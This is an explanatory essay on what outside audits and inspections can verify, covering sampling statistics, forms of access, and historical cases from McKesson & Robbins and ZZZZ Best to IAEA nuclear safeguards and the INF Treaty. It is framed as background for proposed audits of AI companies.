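# Insider access for outside auditors and inspectors: what it has verified and what it has missed

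## What an outside inspection can establish

In an outside inspection, people who do not belong to an organisation or state examine it to check something it has claimed about itself. Accountants examine company books, for example, and weapons inspectors visit the sites that a treaty covers. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the party making it does not fully control. It has recently been proposed for AI companies too. Some of them publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the details of how these companies build, test and safeguard their models remain largely opaque to outsiders. What an inspector could establish about such a company depends on general points about claims, access and sampling, which are easier to illustrate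 with a more ordinary business.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a food wholesaler stores meat in three cold rooms. Its written policy requires a supervisor to visit the rooms every working morning (250 a year), read the thermometers, sign a sheet, and hold back the stock if any room is above 5 °C. A supermarket that buys the meat sends an inspector.

To check whether a declared fact is correct, for instance that room 2 was at 4 °C on the morning of 3 March, an inspector needs a second record of it. This could be the refrigeration unit's memory, preferably obtained from the firm that services the unit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, information from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than the company's own files,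 and evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly.

Accurate readings from three rooms do not show that the declaration is complete, because the wholesaler may have left a fourth room off its list. To find that room, the inspector needs records that would show it, such as an electricity bill, a lease or the addresses on delivery notes. Written confirmations from third parties can also support completeness. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* gives the example of debt, since a lender knows about a loan that the borrower omitted. The distinction between correctness and completeness is also central to nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, and its glossary of inspection terms (IAEA, 2022) applies both terms to states' declarations. A finding of completeness is always weaker in form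 than a finding of correctness, because it reports only that the inspectors looked in certain places, by certain means, and found no sign of anything missing.

A claim that staff followed a procedure throughout a period needs evidence from the whole period. Watching the supervisor do the round one morning gives the inspector evidence for that morning only, and the supervisor knows someone is watching. The PCAOB notes both limits of observation in its evidence standard. The signed sheets cover the year, but a signature shows only that someone signed, so the inspector would also want the door-swipe data for the cold rooms. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, an auditor should ordinarily count a missing sheet as a failure to follow the procedure. Such a failure does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong with the product, since the meat may have been cold on a day when nobody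 checked it.

The remaining claim is that the procedure is adequate to its purpose, and the sheets don't help to test it. All 250 may be genuine and the policy may still be useless, because a compressor that breaks down at noon can leave the meat warm until the next morning's round. To judge adequacy, the inspector has to know how fast the rooms warm up and how fast bacteria grow, and needs a standard that the wholesaler did not invent. Auditors of financial controls usually have one. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* requires them to use the same recognised control framework that management uses for its yearly evaluation. In a field without a settled framework, the judgment depends much more on the inspector's own expertise, and two competent inspectors may disagree.

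### Forms of access

The most limited form of access is a set of documents that the company selects. An inspector can test these for consistency and compare them with outside facts, but cannot generalise from them. Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, auditors may not project results to the whole population even from items they chose themselves for being large or suspicious, and items the company chose support still less. Third-party documents are somewhat weaker evidence if they reach the inspector through the company. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors who receive outside information from the company in electronic form to find out how the company obtained and handled it. They must also test either whether the company altered the information or whether its controls over the information work.

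Inspectors have deeper access when they select the records themselves. The wholesaler hands over its full register of daily sheets, and the inspector chooses which sheets to examine. This makes random sampling possible if the register is complete, which the inspector has to test separately.

An inspector who enters the premises can count the rooms, put an independent thermometer in each, and find things that appear in no record. But a visit shows only the conditions at that time, and a company that has notice can prepare. A wholesaler with two warehouses could move its only set of accurate thermometers from the first to the second before the inspector gets there. Nuclear inspectors call this borrowing, and the IAEA counters it by inspecting two or more facilities at the same time. The agency may also carry out some routine inspections without notice. A state, however, may ask for managed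 access, which is entry under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection.

Private interviews can reveal practices that nobody wrote down. A warehouse worker may mention that the supervisor signs the whole week's sheets on Friday afternoon, and is more likely to mention it if the supervisor is not in the room. Interviews are most useful for deciding where to look next. The PCAOB does not accept company staff's answers alone as sufficient support for a conclusion that a control works.

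The deepest form of access is permanent presence, which the IAEA calls continuous inspection. Inspectors witness key operations and record operating data as they go. The purpose is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what happened to an item between one check and the next. Inspectors can sometimes maintain that record with seals and cameras instead of a person on site. Permanent presence removes the gaps between checks, but an inspector stationed in one warehouse still can't see what happens in another across town. Other forms of access are also still needed, because an inspector stationed in the building without a right to see the books may learn less than a visitor who has that right.

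### Sources of access

Any of these forms can rest on a contract, a statute, a treaty, a court order or a condition of market entry. That basis affects what happens when the inspected party refuses a request.

Under a contract, the two sides negotiate the scope, and the usual remedy for refusal is to end the relationship. Outside assessors who see non-public information at AI companies typically work under such contracts. According to Brundage and colleagues, the public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A statute applies to companies that never agreed to inspection and can make refusal an offence, but the inspector has only the powers its wording grants.

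Treaties bind states that have consented in advance, often to detailed terms. On a routine visit under a comprehensive agreement (one covering all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities), IAEA inspectors have access only to agreed "strategic points" and the accounting records. To go further, they can seek a special inspection, which starts with consultations and requires the state's agreement to the additional access. A court order binds one party in one dispute, usually for a limited time, and a judge can enforce it. A company can refuse a condition of market entry and stay out of the market. The supermarket's inspector has this kind of leverage as well as a contract, and such combinations are common.

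The source of access also affects who chooses the inspector, who pays, and who reads the result. A company that commissions its own inspection may control all three, even if the inspector has seen a great deal.

### What a random sample can find

Few inspectors can read everything, so they sample. If the sample is random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of records, d the number of failures among them and n the size of the sample. C(N, n) is the number of different samples of size n that one can draw from N records, and C(N−d, n) is the number of those that contain no failure. The fraction is therefore the chance of drawing a clean sample, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of finding something.

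Suppose that the wholesaler's staff skipped the morning round on 5 of the 250 days and left those sheets blank. An inspector pulls 25 sheets, one in ten, at random. The chance that all five blank sheets are among the 225 not pulled is 225/250 × 224/249 × 223/248 × 222/247 × 221/246, or about 59%. The inspector therefore has about a 41% chance of finding at least one skipped day.

| Sheets sampled | Chance of a find if staff skipped 1 day | Chance of a find if staff skipped 5 days | Chance of a find if the 5 days are not on the list |
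|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 41% | 0% |
| 50 | 20% | 68% | 0% |
| 100 | 40% | 92% | 0% |
| 112 | 45% | 95% | 0% |

Inspectors often start with the chance of detection they want and calculate the sample size they need. The IAEA uses the approximation n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where β is the acceptable chance of missing every falsified item and D is the smallest number of falsified items that would add up to a significant diversion. For the wholesaler, with β at 5% and D at 5, this gives 113 sheets, one more than the exact formula gives.

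Financial auditors, by contrast, tend to set a tolerable failure rate and test whether the true rate is likely to exceed it. In a PCAOB example with a tolerable rate of 5%, an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. The wholesaler, whose rate is 2%, could properly pass that test despite five skipped days. Whether this matters depends on the procedure. A business can tolerate a few unsigned expense claims, but for some safety checks the inspector needs to find even a single omission.

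The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every failure they see. The IAEA separates the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it as defective, and detection requires doing both. If the supervisor later filled in the five blank sheets with invented readings, and the inspector spots an invented sheet half the time, the chance of detection from checking 25 sheets falls from 41% to about 23%.

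The last column of the table shows the most important case, in which the wholesaler removes the five days from the list before handing it over. The inspector then draws from 245 records that contain no failures. With N at 245 and d at 0, the fraction equals 1 and the probability of a find is zero, even if the inspector checks all 245. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), defines a population as both the set of data from which auditors select a sample and the set about which they want to draw a conclusion. Leaving records off the list makes those two sets differ, and auditors can't learn anything about the missing records by sampling from the list.

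To find omitted items, the PCAOB tells auditors to sample from a source that includes them. An auditor looking for sales that a company never recorded starts from the shipping documents, not the sales ledger. In the wholesaler's case a calendar is enough, since there were 250 working days but only 245 sheets. Missing checks are much harder to find when a check is required only after some event, such as the arrival of a warm delivery, and only the company records whether the event took place.

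### Error and concealment

Sampling theory fits honest mistakes well, because a supervisor who forgets the round on five mornings doesn't try to keep the blank sheets from the inspector. Someone who wants to hide those mornings can forge the sheets, remove them, or keep the inspector out of the room where they are. The IAEA lists comparable methods for nuclear material, including false records, dummy items in place of missing ones, and obstacles to inspectors' access. Random selection prevents people from knowing in advance which items the inspector will examine, but it doesn't protect against tampering with the list from which those items are selected.

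Some inspection schemes require the inspected party to commit to its reported data before it knows when inspectors will come. At certain nuclear fuel plants, the operator files its operating data almost in real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on randomly chosen dates. An operator who wants to cheat must file false data every day and hope no inspector arrives before the next filing.

A company's own safeguards have the same weakness. An internal control is a procedure inside an organisation that is meant to prevent or catch errors and misconduct, and the PCAOB considers such controls usually more likely to miss a misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error. The people best placed to commit fraud can often override the controls. Auditors are not expert forgery examiners, and the PCAOB does not expect them to be, but they must do more work if something suggests that a document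 may not be authentic. A single deliberate irregularity is therefore more significant than its share of the sample. An inspector who finds one forged sheet among 25 has more reason to doubt the other 24, and anything else the forger was responsible for, than one who finds a forgotten sheet.

### What a clean report covers

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion is meant to give. Reasonable assurance, the standard for a full financial audit, is high but not absolute. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* requires auditors to obtain it about whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, "due to error or fraud". Limited assurance is lower and involves less testing, and the auditor usually concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement is wrong. Neither level offers certainty, and the IAEA likewise speaks of "credible" assurances and accepts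 that absolute ones are impossible.

Even reasonable assurance may depend partly on the inspected party's own controls. In an appendix to its sampling standard, the PCAOB models the risk of a wrong conclusion as the product of four risks: that a misstatement arises, that the company's controls miss it, that the auditor's plausibility checks miss it, and that the auditor's detailed tests miss it. If the auditor assumes that misstatements will arise, wants to keep the overall risk at 5%, and does not rely on the controls or the plausibility checks, the detailed tests can have at most a 5% chance of missing a misstatement. If the auditor judges that the controls would miss half of the misstatements and the plausibility checks 30%, the detailed tests can have a 33% chance of missing one, which allows a much smaller sample. An auditor who has overrated the controls will then have tested too little.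 The model also treats as negligible the risks that someone concealing a misstatement exploits, namely that the auditor uses the wrong procedure or fails to recognise a visible misstatement.

The words "no failures found" mean little until the reader knows which of the four claims the inspector tested, what list the sample came from, how many failures the inspector would tolerate, what the inspector had no right to see, and which dates the work covered. The dates are easy to overlook. In the United States, an audit opinion on a company's financial controls concerns their state at the end of the year, so a company can still receive a clean opinion if a control failed all spring but worked again well before December. Brundage and colleagues want reports on AI companies to state their scope, their level of assurance, and the conditions under which the findings lapse, because a change to a model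 or its surrounding software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

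## How financial auditors gained access to company records, 1933 to 2001

### Why a company opens its books

American auditors gained access to company records mainly because companies needed certified accounts to enter the securities markets. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wanted to sell securities to the public had to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and allowed it to require certified annual accounts from listed companies. Neither law gave accountants a right to demand a client's papers. They had to negotiate for access, and their leverage was that the company needed their certificate. They were also largely free to decide how to do the work, and in 1939 Time's *After McKesson's* described their functions as "virtually unregulated by law".

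Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 499* (2006), auditors of British companies have a right to see the company's books, accounts and vouchers "at all times", and to require whatever information and explanations they think necessary. Explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) trace these rights to an act of 1985, and say that auditors who cannot get all the information they need must state this in their report. The 1985 act originally required a company's officers, and any subsidiaries incorporated in Great Britain, to answer auditors' questions. In 2004 Parliament extended this duty to employees and anyone holding the company's books, in the part of a new act titled *Auditors, accounts, directors' liabilities and investigations*. Anyone who knowingly misleads an auditor commits an offence.

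Even this right does not cover legally privileged material. American auditors face a similar limit. The bar's policy, which the PCAOB reproduces as *AU Section 337C*, is that lawyers should not have to answer auditors' general inquiries about possible claims against a client. The bar argues that companies obey the law better if they can consult their lawyers freely. As a result, an auditor with access to every ledger may still not learn of a claim that nobody has yet made.

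An auditor and its client normally record their terms in an engagement letter. In September 1986 the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney sent one to ZZZZ Best, a Californian carpet-cleaning company. The firm listed its services, estimated the fee for a full audit at $24,000 to $29,000, and warned that an audit based on tests would not necessarily reveal irregularities. The textbook case *ZZZZ Best Company, Inc*, in *Auditing Cases*, reproduces the letter from hearings of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Failure of ZZZZ Best Co* (1988). Accountants' professional code also forbids them to disclose a client's confidential information without the client's consent, except in cases such as a subpoena.

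Managers sign a letter vouching for what they have told the auditors. The accounting profession issued guidance on such letters in March 1941, as the fourth of its *Statements on Auditing Procedure*. By signing, named people commit to particular statements, which makes it harder for them to plead a misunderstanding later. The letter can't verify anything, though, because it comes from the people whose claims the auditors are checking.

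### McKesson & Robbins

At the end of 1937, the drug company McKesson & Robbins reported about $44.3 million of inventory and $25.8 million of receivables (money owed by customers). About $10 million of the inventory and $9 million of the receivables did not exist, according to a confidential letter that the accounting profession's national body sent its members during the SEC's hearings on the case (American Institute of Accountants, 1939). Henselmann and Hofmann's *McKesson & Robbins (1938)* puts the invented items at more than a fifth of the company's stated assets.

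The Institute's letter reported an allegation that three brothers had run the scheme from inside under assumed names. One was the president, another was the assistant treasurer in charge of buying crude drugs, and the third was the head of the stock department. A fourth brother helped from outside. On paper, the company bought crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers and sold them abroad through an agency called W. W. Smith & Co. Another Canadian business, Manning & Company, appeared to collect the customers' money and pay the suppliers. All seven businesses were dummies. The company's regular clerks entered the false transactions in the same books as genuine sales, working from false or forged orders, invoices and shipping notices.

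The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. They compared stock sheets with the running inventory record, and prices with purchase invoices and trade journals. For the receivables, they examined copies of customers' invoices, shipping notices and records of later payments. These documents agreed with one another because the conspirators had designed them to. The drugs were supposedly stored in Bridgeport, Connecticut, until 1934, and by the suppliers after that. From then on, the auditors received written confirmations of the quantities at their offices, mailed directly from the suppliers. Those also appear to have been forgeries.

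The auditors neither watched anyone count the stock nor wrote to the customers. At the time, accountants who took either step usually did so as extra work by arrangement with the client, or because they thought a particular case needed it. The auditors relied on certificates from company officials for the quantity and condition of the inventory, and the balance sheet disclosed this in parentheses. They raised the idea of writing to customers with the president, who asked them not to. They agreed partly because the foreign accounts showed large collections and partly because W. W. Smith had guaranteed the company against losses of up to $900,000. W. W. Smith was a dummy company, and its guarantee covered about a tenth of the invented balances.

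The McKesson scandal broke in December 1938. The company's president, F. Donald Coster, shot himself on 16 December (Time, *McKesson Leaves the Court*). On 29 December the SEC ordered hearings, which it later summarised in *Accounting Series Release No. 019* (1940).

The Institute had already changed its procedures by then. Its October 1939 statement, *Extensions of Auditing Procedure*, opens the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). If inventory was a material part of the accounts, the auditor should attend the stocktaking, observe how staff did it, and ask for test counts if necessary. If receivables were significant, the auditor should confirm them by writing directly to the debtors. Both rules applied "wherever practicable and reasonable". The auditor could accept a custodian's written confirmation of goods in outside warehouses, but had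 to inquire further if the goods were a significant part of the company's assets. The Institute maintained that existing methods had nearly always proved sufficient, and it presented the change as a response to public demand. It also stressed that accountants were not valuers or experts in materials. An accountant who watched staff count drums of a drug, for example, might be unable to tell whether they contained the right drug.

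These rules would probably have exposed the missing drugs before 1935, when an auditor could have gone to Bridgeport to look for them. It is less clear that they would have done so in 1937, because the auditors already had direct confirmations from the supposed custodians. The result would have depended on the further inquiries, which the Institute did not specify. At the hearings, SEC lawyers had asked more pointedly whether auditors should check that the companies their clients deal with exist.

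A confirmation is also weak evidence if the person who replies depends on the client. The SEC's chief accountant described an example in February 1940, in Release No. 13 of the *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). Accountants asked an affiliate of their client to confirm that the client owed it $54,000, and the affiliate did. They then found transactions that reduced the debt to $39,000, asked again, and received confirmation of that figure too. One officer was responsible for both companies' accounts, and neither company had worked out the balance for itself.

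Auditors can also be misled when a debtor doesn't reply. The American Institute of Accountants' *Confirmation of Receivables (Positive and Negative Methods)* (1944) dealt with two kinds of request. A positive request asks the debtor to reply in any case, while a negative request asks for a reply only if the balance is wrong. With a negative request, the auditor can't distinguish an unopened letter from agreement.

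### Relying on a client's controls

Auditors decide how much to test partly by judging how well the client checks itself. The Institute's 1939 statement made it their duty to review a company's internal controls and decide how far they could rely on them. From the early 1980s American standards expressed the same reasoning as a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

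This is a shorter version of the PCAOB's four-factor model of the risk of a wrong conclusion. It combines the auditor's plausibility checks and detailed tests into one factor, detection risk. The other two factors are inherent risk, the chance that a misstatement arises, and control risk, the chance that the company's controls miss it.

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, puts inherent risk at 80%, and believes that the client's controls would miss a quarter of material misstatements. Detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.25), or 25%. If 5% of the records in a large population are wrong, and the auditor recognises every wrong record, a random sample of 28 records is enough. An auditor who did not rely on the controls would need 55.

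| Share of misstatements the auditor thinks the controls miss | Detection risk allowed | Records tested | Audit risk if the controls in fact catch nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.25% | 55 | 5% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 41 | 10% |
| 25% | 25% | 28 | 20% |

In the last row, the auditor's belief is wrong, so the auditor tests about half as many records as necessary and runs four times the intended risk, while the working papers still show the intended 5%. Controls are likely to catch nothing when the managers who run them are falsifying the records, and those are the cases that matter most.

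An auditor who discovers the mistake in time can correct it by testing more records, but more testing doesn't expose good forgeries. At McKesson, false invoices and shipping notices satisfied both the company's clerks and the auditors. If auditors can't tell a false sale from a real one by examining the paperwork, detection risk is 100% whatever the sample size, and audit risk in this example rises to 80%. The formula multiplies the risks as if they were independent, but a single forger can raise two of them at once. The auditor then needs evidence from outside the company, but a client can control that too, as the next case shows.

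### ZZZZ Best

Barry Minkow started ZZZZ Best as a teenager in his parents' garage near Los Angeles. By 1986 the company claimed to earn most of its money by restoring buildings for insurance companies after fires and floods. The work was fictitious, and the contracts were with Interstate Appraisal Services, which Minkow had set up for the fraud and his accomplice Tom Padgett ran. The first auditor, George Greenspan, asked Padgett to confirm the contracts, and Padgett did. Greenspan, who had not visited any of the sites, later told Congress that at least six sources, including payments, had satisfied him that the jobs existed.

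Minkow's investment banker wanted a better-known auditor, so Minkow hired Ernst & Whinney. Larry Gray, a partner at the firm, insisted on seeing a restoration job. The contracts gave no addresses, and Minkow told the accountants the locations were secret, according to *The Gatekeepers Are Still Accountable Even After Central Bank*, a 1996 article by Labaton, a lawyer who had represented investors against Ernst & Whinney. Eventually Minkow agreed to show Gray a building in Sacramento.

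Auditing Cases recounts that two of Minkow's associates found a large building under construction and got the keys for a weekend by saying that a big tenant wanted to look round. They put up signs naming ZZZZ Best as the contractor. They also paid a guard to expect the visitors, and prosecutors later said that he greeted two of the conspirators by name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Behind Sting Operations for ZZZZ Best Given 5-Year Sentence*. Gray toured the building on Sunday 23 November 1986. By chance, he had picked out the same building on his own a month earlier as the likely site because of the construction work there. This must have looked to him like independent support for the company's story. He wrote in a memo that the tour had given him insight into "the scope of the damage", although there had been no damage.

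Before the tour, Gray had signed a letter on the firm's behalf promising to come alone, to keep the location from everyone else, including his own colleagues, and to make no follow-up calls to contractors, insurers, the building's owner or anyone else involved. A company might ask for any of these promises to protect a customer's privacy. But the promise not to call kept Gray from asking the owner, who could have told him at once that no flood had happened and that ZZZZ Best had no contract. Gray could still confirm that a building existed and that work was going on inside it, but neither fact showed whether ZZZZ Best had a contract.

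The letter does not explain everything the firm missed. When a congressman asked Gray whether he had checked the building permit, Gray replied that it wasn't necessary because he had seen detailed paperwork at the client. Looking up the permit would arguably not have broken his promise. In February 1987 he visited a second building, in San Diego. According to Labaton, the contract covered 782,000 square feet of carpet, while Gray testified that the building had eight floors of about 15,000 square feet each. The contract was therefore for more than six times the building's floor area, and Gray could have compared the figures without telephoning anyone. Labaton had an interest in making the firm look careless, but he reprints the contract.

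In April 1987 an informant offered to sell Ernst & Whinney proof of a massive fraud at one of its clients for $25,000. The firm refused to pay, and he withdrew the allegation after Minkow bribed him. Minkow told the auditors he did not know the man, but on 29 May they found cheques Minkow had written to him. The firm resigned on 2 June without completing an audit. It did not disclose its suspicions to the SEC until 16 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best Case Places SEC Procedures Under Scrutiny*, and people kept buying the shares in the meantime. SEC rules allowed the company 15 days to report a change of auditor and the outgoing auditor another 30 to comment. The SEC later shortened both periods.

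### The expectation gap

Accountants call the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors undertake to do the "expectation gap." SEC lawyers had raised the problem at the McKesson hearings, when they asked whether the public could properly expect that a company's assets exist, or that an audit will have disclosed any fraud.

The Institute replied in 1939 that an ordinary audit is not designed to find every theft, and that an auditor is not "an insurer or guarantor". It argued that finding all dishonesty would mean examining every transaction, at a cost out of proportion to the benefit. It added that most staff are honest, and that a company's own controls are the main protection against those who aren't. This is a good reason not to search for every small theft, but it is much less convincing for a case like McKesson. Accounts that overstate assets by $19 million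 mislead investors whether the cause is error or fraud, and the purpose of the audit is to give an opinion on the accounts. The company's controls also couldn't offer much protection when the president and the head of the stock department were apparently involved in the fraud.

Leroy Gardner, Ernst & Whinney's regional accounting director, told Congress that the firm was a victim of a "well-orchestrated fraud" and had done more than the rules required, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best's Accountants Cited for Laxity* (1988). The firm could also point out that it had never given an audit opinion on ZZZZ Best. Its report for the December 1986 share sale, which raised $13.2 million, was a review of three months' accounts, which gives only limited assurance. The firm had stated in its engagement letter that nobody should rely on that work to reveal fraud. Investors may not have noticed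 the difference between a review and an audit. Labaton says that the underwriter required a large accounting firm for its prestige.

Melvyn Weiss, a lawyer for the investors, argued that the soaring profits and vague contracts should have prompted further inquiry. His argument does not require auditors to catch every fraud, and it is close to the profession's own rule. Under the 1939 statement, auditors may rely on a client's integrity until something arouses suspicion, and must then extend their work. By the time of the Sacramento tour, the firm knew that contracts worth millions fitted on a single page and gave no address. Its files also held a credit report that rated Interstate, the only customer for the restoration work, at $50. Gray replied that hindsight makes such things look clearer than they were. There is some truth in this, but the mismatch in San Diego was visible on the day.

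Critics also objected to the firm's silence. Robert Bonner, the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, thought auditors should have to report their suspicions to law enforcement. Confidentiality helps persuade clients to open their books, but in this case it meant that investors did not receive the warning that the client's directors had already been given. In June, Gray told the incoming auditor, Price Waterhouse, that pending an investigation by the board, he had no reservations about the managers' integrity.

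The SEC took no action against the firm. Investors sued it along with lawyers and bankers, and Labaton reports that the investors recovered more than half of their losses. Changes to the professional rules met some of the critics' objections. From 1988 an American standard required auditors to design their work to give reasonable assurance of finding material fraud as well as material error. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 added a reporting duty. If auditors told a company's board about a serious illegal act that managers had failed to remedy, the board had one business day to inform the SEC, and if it did not, the auditors had to do so. Auditors had both duties when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001.

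## Counting declared weapons and nuclear material, 1957 to 2026

Inspectors of nuclear material and missiles have had two advantages over the auditors of McKesson and ZZZZ Best. Governments promised by treaty to let them in, and the inspectors could count or measure the stock themselves. The IAEA, founded in 1957, at first inspected only particular plants and materials that a state had agreed to place under safeguards, the agency's term for its checks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required countries that joined without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972) sets out the standard terms, usually called INFCIRC/153.

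India, Israel and Pakistan still have the older, narrower kind of agreement, which covers only the items on a list. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that the items under safeguards had remained in peaceful activities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Because of that narrow scope, the conclusion can be correct even though India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons and most experts believe that Israel has them too.

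### How the agency checks a state's accounts

Under INFCIRC/153, the state keeps the accounts and the agency audits them. The state first reports all the material the agreement covers and describes how each plant is laid out and run. The agency uses these descriptions to define material balance areas, zones where everything that enters, leaves or stays can be measured. The plant operator then records every batch, and the state reports changes in the stock each month. Periodically, the operator measures everything on hand, and the state has 30 days to send the agency the resulting balance.

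Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records, and the records with the material. They can make their own measurements, watch the operator calibrate instruments, and take duplicate samples for analysis. They can also seal containers and install cameras if the state has agreed to this in the detailed arrangements. An intact seal lets them rely on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it.

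The state can reject individual inspectors and send an escort with the others. It usually gets a week's notice of a routine inspection, or 24 hours at plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium. The agreement also caps the amount of inspection, at 50 inspector-days a year for a reactor. When the agency decides how much to inspect within the caps, it has to consider how good the state's accounting system is and how independent that system is of the plant operators. Financial auditors make a similar judgment when they decide how far to rely on a client's controls.

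The formal result for each area is a figure for "material unaccounted for", with its limits of accuracy. The agency judges whether this figure matters by using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). The IAEA also set time goals, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. It aimed to detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

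Some critics consider the quantities far too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper from the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, repeats the group's proposal to cut the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium quantity to about 1 kg.

### Measurement error at a large plant

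At most reactors, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies one by one, and the amount unaccounted for should be zero. Reprocessing plants are much harder to check. They dissolve spent fuel and separate the plutonium, so inspectors have to measure liquids and powders, and the balance almost never closes exactly. The IAEA calculates the amount unaccounted for as

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

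where both stocks are measured amounts. CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group, gives figures for 2007 for part of the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan, from the separation of plutonium to its storage. The year began with 737 kg of plutonium, and the plant separated another 1,880 kg. About 4.2 kg went to waste or was lost through radioactive decay. The books therefore showed 2,612.8 kg, but the measured stock was 1.3 kg lower, so MUF was 1.3 kg.

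The measured shortfall of 1.3 kg is well under a significant quantity, but it is reassuring only if the measurements were precise. If the 1,880 kg figure had a standard error of 0.5%, or about 9 kg, the shortfall would be compatible with both no loss and a loss of 8 kg.

The difficulty grows with the size of the plant. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, returns to an estimate that the physicist Marvin Miller made for Rokkasho at full capacity. The smallest loss that material accounting could be expected to detect was

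E = 3.29 × δ × A

where A is the amount of plutonium passing through between stocktakings and δ is the relative error in measuring it. Miller took δ as 1%, then the international standard for such plants, and assumed one stocktaking a year. E came to 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

That result implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg and a standard error of about 75 kg. To keep false alarms to 5%, the agency would have to ignore any shortfall under 1.645 standard errors, or 123 kg. For a 95% chance that the measured shortfall exceeds this threshold, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard errors above it, which gives the factor of 3.29. The same assumptions give the chance of an alarm for other losses.

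| Plutonium missing over the year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 28% |
| 123 kg | 50% |
| 246 kg | 95% |

A loss of 8 kg, which the agency counts as enough for a bomb, would barely change the chance of an alarm. Monthly stocktaking would reduce E to about 20 kg on the same assumptions, but a full stocktaking interrupts production. More frequent measurement also doesn't remove a systematic error, such as a scale that always reads low.

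Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of plutonium fuel. These figures cover only accounting, and a thief would also have to get the material past seals, cameras and radiation detectors. But false records can keep a shortfall from appearing at all. The IAEA notes that inspectors can then detect a removal only by measuring the containers and comparing the results with the operator's figures.

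Several plants have had large discrepancies. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, the amount unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg by 1994. Much of it appeared to be powder stuck inside the equipment, but the agency could not rule out with 95% confidence that at least 8 kg had gone elsewhere. According to Lyman, the operator resisted cutting the equipment open until an American campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and by November 1996 it reported that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for.

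Dawn reported in January 2003 that the reprocessing plant in the same town had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than the fuel was estimated to contain. Officials mostly blamed measurement and miscalculation. Japan later attributed all but 59 kg of the difference to waste and radioactive decay, though Lyman doubts that anyone could know the amounts in the waste so precisely.

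At the British plant Thorp, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium onto the floor of a sealed area, and nobody noticed for about eight months. The plant's own accounting staff were the first to see a discrepancy, in March 2005. Nobody had stolen anything, but the European inspectorate responsible for Thorp aimed to detect the diversion of 8 kg within a month.

### Missiles under the INF Treaty

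Missiles are easier to check than plutonium in solution because inspectors can count them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. This simplified inspection, because even one such missile would be a violation after the deadline for destruction.

The two governments exchanged lists of missiles, launchers and sites. In July and August 1988, each sent baseline inspectors to the other's listed sites to compare the lists with what was there. Inspectors then watched the other side burn, blow up or crush its missiles, and made close-out visits to bases from which missiles had been removed. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The treaty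 let each side remove the nuclear warheads and guidance equipment first, so inspectors did not verify that any warheads were destroyed.

Short-notice inspections tested whether banned missiles had returned. Each side could carry out 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival in the country, but named the site only after landing. The host then could not move relevant equipment out of the site. The team could choose only from the agreed list of sites.

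Each side could also keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's factories, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, where workers had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile.

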